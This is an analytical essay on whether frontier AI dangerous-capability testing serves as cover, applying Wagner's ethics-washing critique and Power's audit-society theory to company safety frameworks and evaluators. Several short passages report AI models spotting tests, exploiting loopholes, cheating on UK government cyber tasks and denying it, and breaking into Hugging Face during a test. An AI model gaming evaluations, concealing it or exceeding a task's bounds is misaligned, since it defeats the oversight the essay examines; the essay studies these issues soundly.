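# Ethics-washing, audit-society and decoupling theory applied to AI safety evaluations

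## How frontier AI models are tested for danger, and why critics call it cover

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The companies publish results and policies stating what they will do if a model shows such an ability. Most of this is voluntary, though California and the European Union have begun to require parts of it by law.

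Some critics argue that the testing is cover, making the building of ever stronger models look supervised when nobody outside the companies can stop it. They draw on older theories about corporate ethics, auditing and the gap between what organisations announce and what they do. Whether those theories fit depends a good deal on how the tests work.

### How a test works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps, drawn from the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. First, testers name a threat, a way the model could do harm. Because they cannot safely test a threat such as the release of a pathogen directly, they then design proxy tasks to stand in for it. Next, they try to get the model to do those tasks. Finally, they compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company has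 said it will add protection, hold the model back or stop training it.

Much depends on the proxy used to measure danger. In biology it may be an uplift study, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people at a harmful task. In computer security it is often a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine security benchmarks that testers learn little from the results. Harder benchmarks cost money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Even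 a good benchmark's results need interpreting. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, urges evaluators to ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, given what the attacker could already do without it.

Reassuring results on a proxy task depend more on assumptions than worrying ones do. If the model does the task, the testers have seen that it can, but inferring from a failure that the model is safe requires three assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart spell out. The testers must have thought of every relevant threat. The proxy must be something a model has to be able to do before it can do the dangerous thing, because otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous. And the testers must have drawn out everything the model is capable of, which people in the field call elicitation. Barnett and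 Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions where the worry is human misuse, since experts can study what human attackers do. They see no clear way to defend them for a model acting on its own, which might take a route no human would consider.

Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full capabilities in a test, has become the most troublesome part of testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped guide, that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A few months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that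 most would not admit it when asked.

Some models may be unsafe even to build, because someone could steal them or they could escape their developers' control. Companies therefore test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop development if they find them. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for someone to detect them. Barnett and Thiergart found no existing method that could establish either.

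### Who runs the tests and where the results appear

AI companies test their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards. Outside evaluators also take part, including Apollo Research and two non-profits, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides the company's use of outsiders into independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. The remaining testers are government institutes such as Britain's. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 and is not releasing it to the public.

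Some outside evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to it with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. The companies grant this access voluntarily and can withhold it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while doubts persisted about the science and the evaluators' independence. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves.

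Most results reach the public in a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's training and testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from companies and outsiders on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports were fairly informative about what the testers examined (1.25 on average) but gave almost no information about how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). In a newer kind of document, the risk report, a company makes an argument instead of listing tests. It sets out what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, then concludes how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic made such reports a requirement for itself in February 2026.

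### What a company promises in a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to publish one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated theirs in 2025. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the model, restrict its use and monitor it in real time.

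OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, so safeguards must be in place during development. Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, rules out releasing a model at its "high" level and calls for development to stop at "critical". xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Each company decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

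Developers can also change their safety commitments. Anthropic had once committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026 but lowered none of its existing protections. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists two sets of protections for each threshold: those the company plans to put in place whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but "cannot commit to following" alone. The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one careful developer stops and the others carry on.

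The same policy loosens the link between test and threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Its threshold for automated research, for example, would be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. No single test score could show whether either condition had been met. The comparison at the end of the four steps has become a matter of judgement, which the company defends in its risk report.

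### Testing a model and auditing a company

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Staufer and colleagues define an audit as a formalised evaluation of a model. Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for formal reviews of a model's performance or of an organisation's compliance with standards and policies. The useful distinction is that an evaluation examines what a model can do, while an audit examines the conduct of the company. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the tests were sound, and whether it acted on the results, so a company can pass an evaluation and fail an audit, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues noted that, as of February 2026, no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks existed.

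Since then some companies have moved towards audits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, rather than testing the model themselves. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz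 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but still welcomed the programme, since no one had forced OpenAI to do anything.

### The suspicion and the plain alternative

The critics can be right even if every test result is honest. A company picks the threats, sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the outcome and can rewrite its policy when a promise becomes burdensome. Outsiders who might object need its goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Nobody is bound to act on a warning either, and the campaigner Gabriel Alfour has argued that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if somebody must, a point that Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* relays. Even a frightening result can help the company, because a model that could break into a bank is evidently a powerful product. Leicht,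 in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, thinks developers have exploited this very effectively, and warns that it puts evaluators under suspicion of collaborating. On this account, testing shows legislators that experts are at work and worried employees that a process exists, while the models keep growing. It cannot stop the next model and can easily make it easier to release.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges concludes that presenting METR as a check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a parallel case against the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The rules cover employment but miss recent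 jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and they cannot address evaluators' hope of being invited back. These are good reasons to expect evaluators to be lenient, but weaker evidence that any particular finding was lenient. Gyges took the point about social ties from METR's own disclosure.

The tests may instead be a real attempt to find danger by people who do not yet know how to do it well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and doubts that anyone can audit much without settled methods to audit against. Some company statements fit this explanation too. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained why it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

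Actions that cost a developer money are better evidence that it takes safety testing seriously than openness about the results. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Another cause was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused, or for how long, if its models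 had not attacked a real company.

### Legitimacy

Weak tests, short deadlines and frank caveats fit both accounts, so more examples of them do little to show which is right. The accounts disagree about what testing does for the company. The critics' argument relies on legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper, which wins it support and freedom to act. An AI company with legitimacy can recruit, sell to governments and train its next model without asking anyone's permission. Good testing would deservedly earn a company some legitimacy, but the critics argue that testing earns it whether or not the tests make anyone safer.

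Three theories try to explain how that could happen. The theory of ethics-washing holds that companies make ethical commitments to look responsible and prevent binding rules. Michael Power's theory of the audit society holds that modern societies respond to demands for accountability by adding more formal checks, which reassure people even when they reveal little. Decoupling theory holds that organisations adopt the procedures expected of them without following them in daily work, or follow them without achieving the goal they were meant to serve. Unlike ethics-washing, the other two explanations don't depend on a motive and could apply even to a company where everyone is sincere.

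## The theory that ethics is an escape from regulation

The charge of ethics-washing grew out of European arguments about technology policy, about five years before Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023. Its best-known statement is Ben Wagner's short essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), which argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to law. Wagner, who then ran a privacy research lab in Vienna, credited the word "ethics-washing" to the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. But *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) cites a 2016 report that already mentioned a "new paradigm of ethics washing".

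### How rights become aspirations

Wagner describes policymakers who agree that something must be done about a technology but struggle to work out what. Binding rules would force them to decide, but a government that cannot or will not regulate can endorse a statement of ethics instead and appear to have acted. Companies also benefit from ethics, which Wagner calls the new "industry self-regulation", because an ethical framework lends purpose to the self-regulation they already practise.

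Wagner also worries that a company known for going further than the law will find it easier to ignore existing laws. Going further than the law is the usual argument for ethical frameworks. He recalls a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then in the middle of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which it had received without a legal basis. The team member blamed the British government. One remark on a panel is weak evidence about a company, but it illustrates the pattern Wagner has in mind, where someone answers a question about legality by talking about good character.

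Wagner's larger example is the European Commission, which in 2018 was planning ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it did not simply call for digital technologies to respect the Charter. The guidelines would restate existing legal rights as ethical aims that companies could adopt or ignore. Wagner calls these "potential fundamental rights", and nobody can claim them or go to court when a company violates them. The Commission threatened stricter rules but never specified what would trigger them. Wagner argues that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission made them binding. Anyone who wanted the rights to be enforceable would therefore have a reason to break the guidelines.

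The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so applying it to a private company usually requires another law, a difficulty Wagner treats only briefly. Ethics guidelines could help bring about such a law as well as delay it. Wagner gives reasons to expect delay, but his two examples cannot show how often it happens.

His point about rights also applies to AI safety. When a company promises to hold back a model that crosses a capability threshold, the promise appears to protect the public, but no member of the public can enforce it. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, outsiders could complain but had no obvious way to hold the company to it.

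### Wagner's six criteria, applied to Anthropic's policy

Wagner did not think every ethical framework was empty. He separated "thin" approaches from "thick" ones and listed six minimum requirements for a thick approach. He wrote the list for ethical and human-rights frameworks for technology, but it can also apply to a safety framework, which contains similar promises. The table applies the list to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and draws on the company's August *Risk Report* (2026).

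| What Wagner asks for | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with everyone who has a stake | Mostly unmet | Outside reviewers assess risk reports. No section is about consulting the public or the people whom a failure would harm. |
| A mechanism for independent outside oversight, which need not be public | Partly met | The policy covers the choice of outside reviewers, their access and the contents of their reviews. Anthropic still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. |
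| Openness about why the company decided as it did | Largely met | Risk reports set out the company's reasoning, and Anthropic posts a marked-up copy of each revision of the policy. It can redact parts of the reports. |
| A stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for the choice | Justified but unstable | Anthropic brought five versions into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In August Anthropic listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. |
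| No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights | Unclear | The policy deals with catastrophic risk and displaces no existing right. It also gives the people at risk nothing they could claim. |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and of what happens in a conflict | Mostly unmet | One appendix deals with commitments that relate to competitors. No section or appendix has conflicts with the law as its subject. |

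Anthropic does best on Wagner's criteria that call for disclosure and worst on those that would restrict its choices. Even its partial pass on oversight is generous, because Wagner requires only that a mechanism exist, not that the overseers be able to stop anything.

The verdict on stability is the most debatable. Anthropic argues that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and a policy on a technology that changes every month would get worse if nobody corrected it. Wagner wants stability because otherwise a company can choose whichever standards suit it at the time. To show whether that has happened, a critic would have to check the marked-up copies for changes that loosened the policy, and see whether any came shortly before a model would have crossed the old threshold, because the number of versions alone cannot show this.

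### The expert group that deleted its red lines

The Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write its guidelines. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, became the best-known critic of the result. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the group had commissioned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik recorded corporate members insisting that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document",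 a remark that the legal scholar Elettra Bietti quotes in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021).

Of the 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 23 came from companies, three came from lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament in March, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) soon reported his warning that technology firms were also paying for university research on ethics to create an illusion of action.

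The best evidence for delay in this case is the group's timetable. Its members also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but they stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because they feared the ethics guidelines would be late. As of April 2019, they had not resumed. Work on ethics displaced work on law during those months, although a shortage of time explains this as well as a deliberate effort to delay regulation does.

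Academics as well as industry pushed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including the danger that AI systems might one day become independent of people. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in, and only a footnote survived. The section was the passage closest to today's worries about frontier AI, and the two apparently opposed it because they thought it was wrong.

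People who repeat the charge of ethics-washing tend to leave out Metzinger's praise for the guidelines. In a single sentence, he called them a compromise he was not proud of and "the best in the world on the subject". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, agreed with both judgements in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

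### Bietti's reply

By then some critics had lost patience with ethics altogether. Philip Alston, a human-rights lawyer, joked at a conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts most of the case against the companies, including that they hire philosophers who have little power over policy and pick employees who won't question the status quo. But Bietti argues that critics make their own mistake, "ethics bashing", when they conclude that ethics is nothing more than a company's public relations.

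Some critics of ethics-washing treat ethics and law as rivals, although legislators and judges also have to make moral judgements. Others equate moral reasoning with the office politics of an ethics board, or set "ethics" against "justice", even though injustice is itself an ethical matter. Bietti's objection is partly practical, because critics who dismiss all ethics as a sham have no grounds left for calling a company's conduct wrong.

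Bietti's criticism of Facebook's Oversight Board avoids this mistake. The board's outside experts rule on which posts Facebook may remove. In the longer version of the argument, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti grants that the board may bring some needed transparency. But it also helps shield Facebook from courts and legislators, and it keeps attention on individual posts while the company goes on designing its News Feed as it likes. This can happen even if everyone on the board is sincere. Dangerous-capability testing could work the same way. An honest argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold can take up all the attention that might have gone to whether the company should build the next model at all.

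Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, thinks Bietti is right to defend ethics but too lenient towards ethicists. If companies can misuse ethics so easily, the way people practise it may be at fault. Van Maanen blames the habit of writing lists of principles, which are detached from particular cases and which companies help produce much more than they help enforce. He would rather ethicists study particular technologies and conflicts in depth and learn from comparable cases. By that standard, testing a model for a specific danger is better than publishing a principle, because testers have to examine a particular model.

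Wagner later softened his view, and Delacroix and Wagner describe ethics as the law's "critical best friend", citing British healthcare, where professional ethics and legal regulation developed together. They also write that ethical initiatives may undermine the law "knowingly or unknowingly", a qualification that would have improved the original essay. In AI, people who dismiss all company testing as theatre risk throwing away information that a regulator would need.

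### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

Companies that build frontier models now talk about safety much more than about ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, 11 of them just once. References to safety rose from 24 in 2021 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, when there were seven to ethics. OpenAI's research publications used the language of ethics more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

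Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they have identified significant ethics-washing, but word counts cannot establish that. OpenAI changed its vocabulary, and they argue plausibly that talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff over people who study justice or work with affected communities. But a company may also write about safety more because it does more safety work. Their most useful finding here is that phrases containing "safety" became procedural, with "safety check" and "safety testing" common by 2025. Tests can produce bad results, unlike published principles such as fairness, so critics of safety work have a record to examine that critics of ethics statements rarely had.

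The accusation changed along with the vocabulary. Some people in AI ethics were already using the term "safety-washing" in about 2018. Around 2022 it spread among people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, who modelled it on greenwashing, the practice of making a business look better for the environment than it is. The classic example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saves money on laundry. Similarly, an AI company might set up a safety team and give it no power, or advertise an ordinary product plan as the safe route to advanced AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, technical sense, for gains in general capability that researchers present as gains in safety.

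Wagner and Metzinger complained that companies were using ethics to escape regulation. The people who adopted the term "safety-washing" often shared the companies' stated fears about AI, but they worried about a different victim, the conscientious person who joins an AI company or donates to a project believing that it reduces the danger. Dangerous-capability testing attracts both complaints because legislators and job applicants see the same published results.

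### Three accusations under one name

Writers who define ethics-washing accuse companies of different things. Metzinger defines it by its purpose, saying that companies organise ethics debates "in order to" delay regulation. Ben Green, who edited *Technology Ethics in Action*, also includes a purpose, but adds that the company talks about ethics without committing to ethical behaviour. Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes someone who appears to take a worry seriously and then dismisses it with a "meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British stamp of product quality). These definitions contain three separate accusations: that a company means to deceive, that its activity delays the law, and that its commitments bind nobody.

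A company that is sincere about ethics may still delay a law, because its efforts may persuade legislators that the matter is in hand. A cynical company may try to delay a law and fail. A company may also keep a promise at some expense, even though nobody could have enforced it.

Calling the whole episode of the European guidelines "ethics-washing" makes three claims sound equally secure, though the evidence for some is weaker. The guidelines certainly bound nobody, because the Commission offered them as voluntary guidance. The interrupted talks are some evidence of delay, though a few lost months need not mean a later law. The case for intent rests mainly on the corporate members' campaign against the red lines, and wanting weaker guidelines is not quite the same as using guidelines to prevent a law.

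### A charge that every result confirms

Suppose a company tests a model and reports that it is safe, and a critic replies that the test was meant to reassure. The company then finds that its next model is dangerous and reports that too, and the critic replies that the company is advertising the model's power. Either reply could be right, given Leicht's point about frightening results, but the two results cannot both be evidence of ethics-washing.

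The reason is a simple fact about probability. Write P(W) for how likely the critic thinks it, before the result is known, that the company is washing. If the result must be either reassuring (R) or alarming (A), then

P(W) = P(W | R) × P(R) + P(W | A) × P(A)

where P(W | R) is how likely the critic should think washing is after a reassuring result, and P(W | A) the same after an alarming one. The critic's starting belief is therefore a weighted average of the two later beliefs, and an average cannot be lower than both of the numbers that go into it. If a reassuring result makes washing more likely, an alarming one must make it less likely.

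Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critic starts out 50 per cent confident that a company is ethics-washing, and thinks that a company engaged in washing would report alarming results 20 per cent of the time and a sincere company 40 per cent. A reassuring result should then raise the critic's suspicion to about 57 per cent, and an alarming one should lower it to about 33 per cent. A critic who thinks both kinds of company are equally likely to report alarming results should stay at 50 per cent whatever the results. That position is consistent, but it means the results are not evidence about washing either way, and the critic needs some other evidence.

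Defenders of the companies can also make their view impossible to disprove, by treating a strong test as evidence that a company is serious and a weak one as evidence only that the science is young. Each side would do better to say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

### What would count against each version

The strongest evidence of deliberate deception would be internal, such as messages showing that managers chose a test for how it would look or buried a bad result. Costly conduct is evidence against it. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause counts against deception, but how much depends on what it costs and how long it lasts, and Anthropic controls its length.

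Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes legislation. The essay lists principles for a law on AI and then the voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them, which is roughly the opposite of offering the steps in place of a law. However, a company can easily call for regulation without meaning it. Facebook and Microsoft were calling for more regulation by 2019, and Delacroix and Wagner note how easy it is to dismiss such statements from powerful companies. Support for a law is better evidence of sincerity when the bill is specific, would restrict the company's own plans and has a real chance of passing. Even then, an established company may like rules that newer rivals cannot afford to follow.

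Showing that voluntary testing delayed regulation requires comparing what legislators did with what they would have done without it. Evidence of delay would include legislators citing voluntary testing as their reason to wait, or countries regulating sooner where companies have promised less. Laws that pass quickly and build on the companies' own tests would be evidence against it. The answer has to come from the legislative record, because a company's motives, openness or good faith don't show whether the law was delayed.

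The charge that commitments bind nobody is the easiest to check, because a reader can look for who may enforce them and what happens after a breach. Anthropic calls its policy "a voluntary framework", so the charge holds for the policy on its own. The November pause does not weaken the charge, since Anthropic can lift the pause as freely as it imposed it. The charge would be weaker if there were a contract, a statute requiring a company to follow its published framework, or an outside body with the power to stop a release.

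## The theory of the audit society

When a company's promises aren't binding, the usual remedy is to have an outsider check whether it keeps them. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics and a former financial auditor, argued that such checking can spread through a society and reassure people without revealing much. He made the argument in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and then in a book, *The Audit Society* (1997).

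Power wrote mainly about Britain, where medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits had spread alongside financial audits since the early 1980s. He traced the growth largely to the "new public management", a movement to run public services more like businesses. Ministers gave hospitals and schools more independence but still had to answer for them, and audits let ministers supervise from a distance.

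In *‘The Audit Society’ in action*, a study of Scotland's health service, Cumming (2014) explains that Power separates the idea of audit from its techniques. The idea is that an independent person can check almost any activity and so make it accountable. The techniques, such as sampling records and reviewing procedures, can establish much less. Power's theory is about what happens when people expect audits to establish more than these techniques can.

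### Control of control

An auditor can count the stock and read every invoice in a corner shop, but not in a large company. Over the twentieth century, auditors of large companies therefore came to rely on internal controls, such as rules about who may approve a payment, and to check that these were working, a practice Power calls the control of control.

The method is easy to apply to new kinds of organization. Hospitals and factories do very different work, but both can keep records and write procedures, so an auditor who knows nothing about surgery can still review how a hospital supervises its surgeons. An environmental auditor may examine the system a company uses to monitor its pollution without measuring the pollution itself. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern complained that official assessments of British universities gave more weight to teaching methods than to what students knew,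 which she compared to giving exam candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

Power contrasts audit with inspection. Inspectors look at the work itself and can impose penalties or refer a case to a higher authority, while auditors look mainly at the management system and their main threat is to publish an unfavourable opinion. Power thought inspectors were taking on the habits of auditors. Checking management systems also has no natural stopping point, because somebody can always audit the auditors.

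### Making things auditable

To make their activities auditable, organisations write procedures, set targets and collect figures that they might not otherwise have needed, and Power argues that this changes the organisations themselves. *In checking, we trust* (1997), a review of Power's book in Times Higher Education by the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, quotes Power's claim that efficiency and effectiveness are "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself".

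Cumming describes research on the Danish armed forces, whose officers believed that criticism from the national audit office had forced a new system of performance measurement on them. The officers could not define measurable results for their military functions, so they redescribed the forces as "Denmark's largest education provider", whose product was trained soldiers. Counting trained soldiers is reasonable, but the count provides little evidence of whether they could defend Denmark.

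An activity can become auditable without being strictly measurable. Power's example is the value of a brand. Auditors can work with an estimate of it once enough people consider the method reasonable and trust the experts who use it. That agreement may rest on good evidence or only on a wish to have a number.

### Why an audit reassures people

Accountants have long known about the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what auditors say it establishes. Many people expect auditors to detect fraud or warn of a coming collapse, while auditors say only that the accounts follow the reporting rules in all important respects. The profession generally treats the gap as an embarrassment, but Power argued in a 1994 essay that it is useful. In his view, auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators can point to a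 level of assurance that the audit does not provide, without either having to lie. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) criticizes Power's essay line by line.

A financial auditor's published opinion consists mostly of standard wording, and the detailed criticisms go to managers in a private letter. Readers learn that an audit took place but cannot tell whether the company passed easily or only just. Power argues that such disclosure pacifies people, since "the fact of being audited deters public curiosity and inquiry".

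Brian Pentland, who studied auditors at work, described their routines as rituals that produce comfort. Power concluded that if people want comfort from an audit, auditing as an institution depends on auditors not being "too 'successful' in finding problems". He recognised that some audits are different. Public auditors who examine whether a government programme gives value for money write long and often hostile reports, and members of parliament may question officials about them. The comfort an audit provides therefore depends a good deal on what the auditors publish and who reads it.

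### BCCI and the response to failure

Trust in auditing survives even serious failures. Power's example is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), whose auditors had approved its accounts for years. In 1991 they reported widespread fraud to the Bank of England, and regulators closed BCCI that July. The law had allowed the auditors to go to the Bank of England earlier but had not required them to. An official inquiry recommended a legal duty to report, and the government introduced one in 1994, so a scandal that had embarrassed auditors led to a larger role for them in supervising banks.

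Power thinks auditing survives such failures because nobody can say exactly what assurance an audit provides. That makes it hard to show that auditing itself has failed, and easier to blame a particular firm and demand better audits. Something similar happened after the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not survive, but Congress responded with a law that made companies report on their internal controls.

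The new duty to report after BCCI was also quite sensible, because auditors see things that regulators don't and the duty makes it harder to withhold them. A failure can be a good reason for more checking, so the fact that audit expands after failures is not enough to show that it is a ritual. Power is more persuasive when he complains that governments kept extending audit without systematic evidence that it worked.

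### Two styles of accountability and two ways to fail

*The Audit Explosion* contrasts two styles of accountability. In one, outside experts check work from a distance after it is done, using numbers and often a single measure. They place little trust in the people they check and discuss the results mostly among themselves. In the other, people close to the work check it as it happens, using qualitative judgement and several measures. They have more autonomy, and there is more public discussion. Power thought Britain had moved too far towards the distant, numerical style, but he did not want to abolish checks or return to the days when professionals answered to nobody.

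He also describes two opposite ways an audit can fail. The first is decoupling, an idea he took from organisational sociology. It occurs when the systems that satisfy auditors operate separately from the real work. British hospitals, for example, once had a target for the share of senior doctors who received a formal appraisal each year, but the target did not measure the quality of the appraisals. Cumming recounts that many doctors treated the appraisal as a formality and practised medicine as before.

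The second is colonisation, in which the demands of being audited reshape the work. Power's example is the periodic assessment of research at British universities, which changed academic work without anyone having to cheat. Academics began to favour articles in prestigious journals over books, and universities bid against one another for prolific researchers, which raised the cost of research. Editing books, organising conferences and reviewing other people's work lost official value because nobody had devised a measure for them.

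Power treats decoupling and colonisation as extremes that few organisations reach. Arnaboldi and Lapsley, whose study of Scottish councils Cumming discusses, found little box-ticking and only partial colonisation. But managers often believed that they spent more time making themselves auditable than doing their jobs, which is a burden even where neither extreme applies.

### The critics and Power's replies

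Critics often complain that Power never defines an audit. Maltby collects activities that share the name, including a personal trainer's audit of a client's muscles and a Scottish school project in which children audit their snacks. If all of these count, the "audit explosion" may only be an increase in the use of the word. Power answers that the vagueness is part of what he wants to explain. Doctors' informal reviews of their results, for example, gained standing when they became "clinical audit". In his 2000 article "Second Thoughts", he added that the word might be losing importance but the demand for monitoring was not. Power's answer explains well why people like the label, but it doesn't support the claim that auditing has exploded, because nobody can count audits without first deciding what to count.

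The shortage of evidence is more serious. Maltby quotes Hood and colleagues, who studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that he had picked cases in which auditing had spread and done harm, which cannot show how common such cases are. Power had left himself open to this criticism by writing in 2003 that research should focus on "the evidence of negative consequences". In a 2008 reply to Maltby, he said that he had been building a theory, for which a systematic survey would have been the wrong kind of support. That is fair, but it means that the book is better at suggesting what to look for than at showing how often it occurs.

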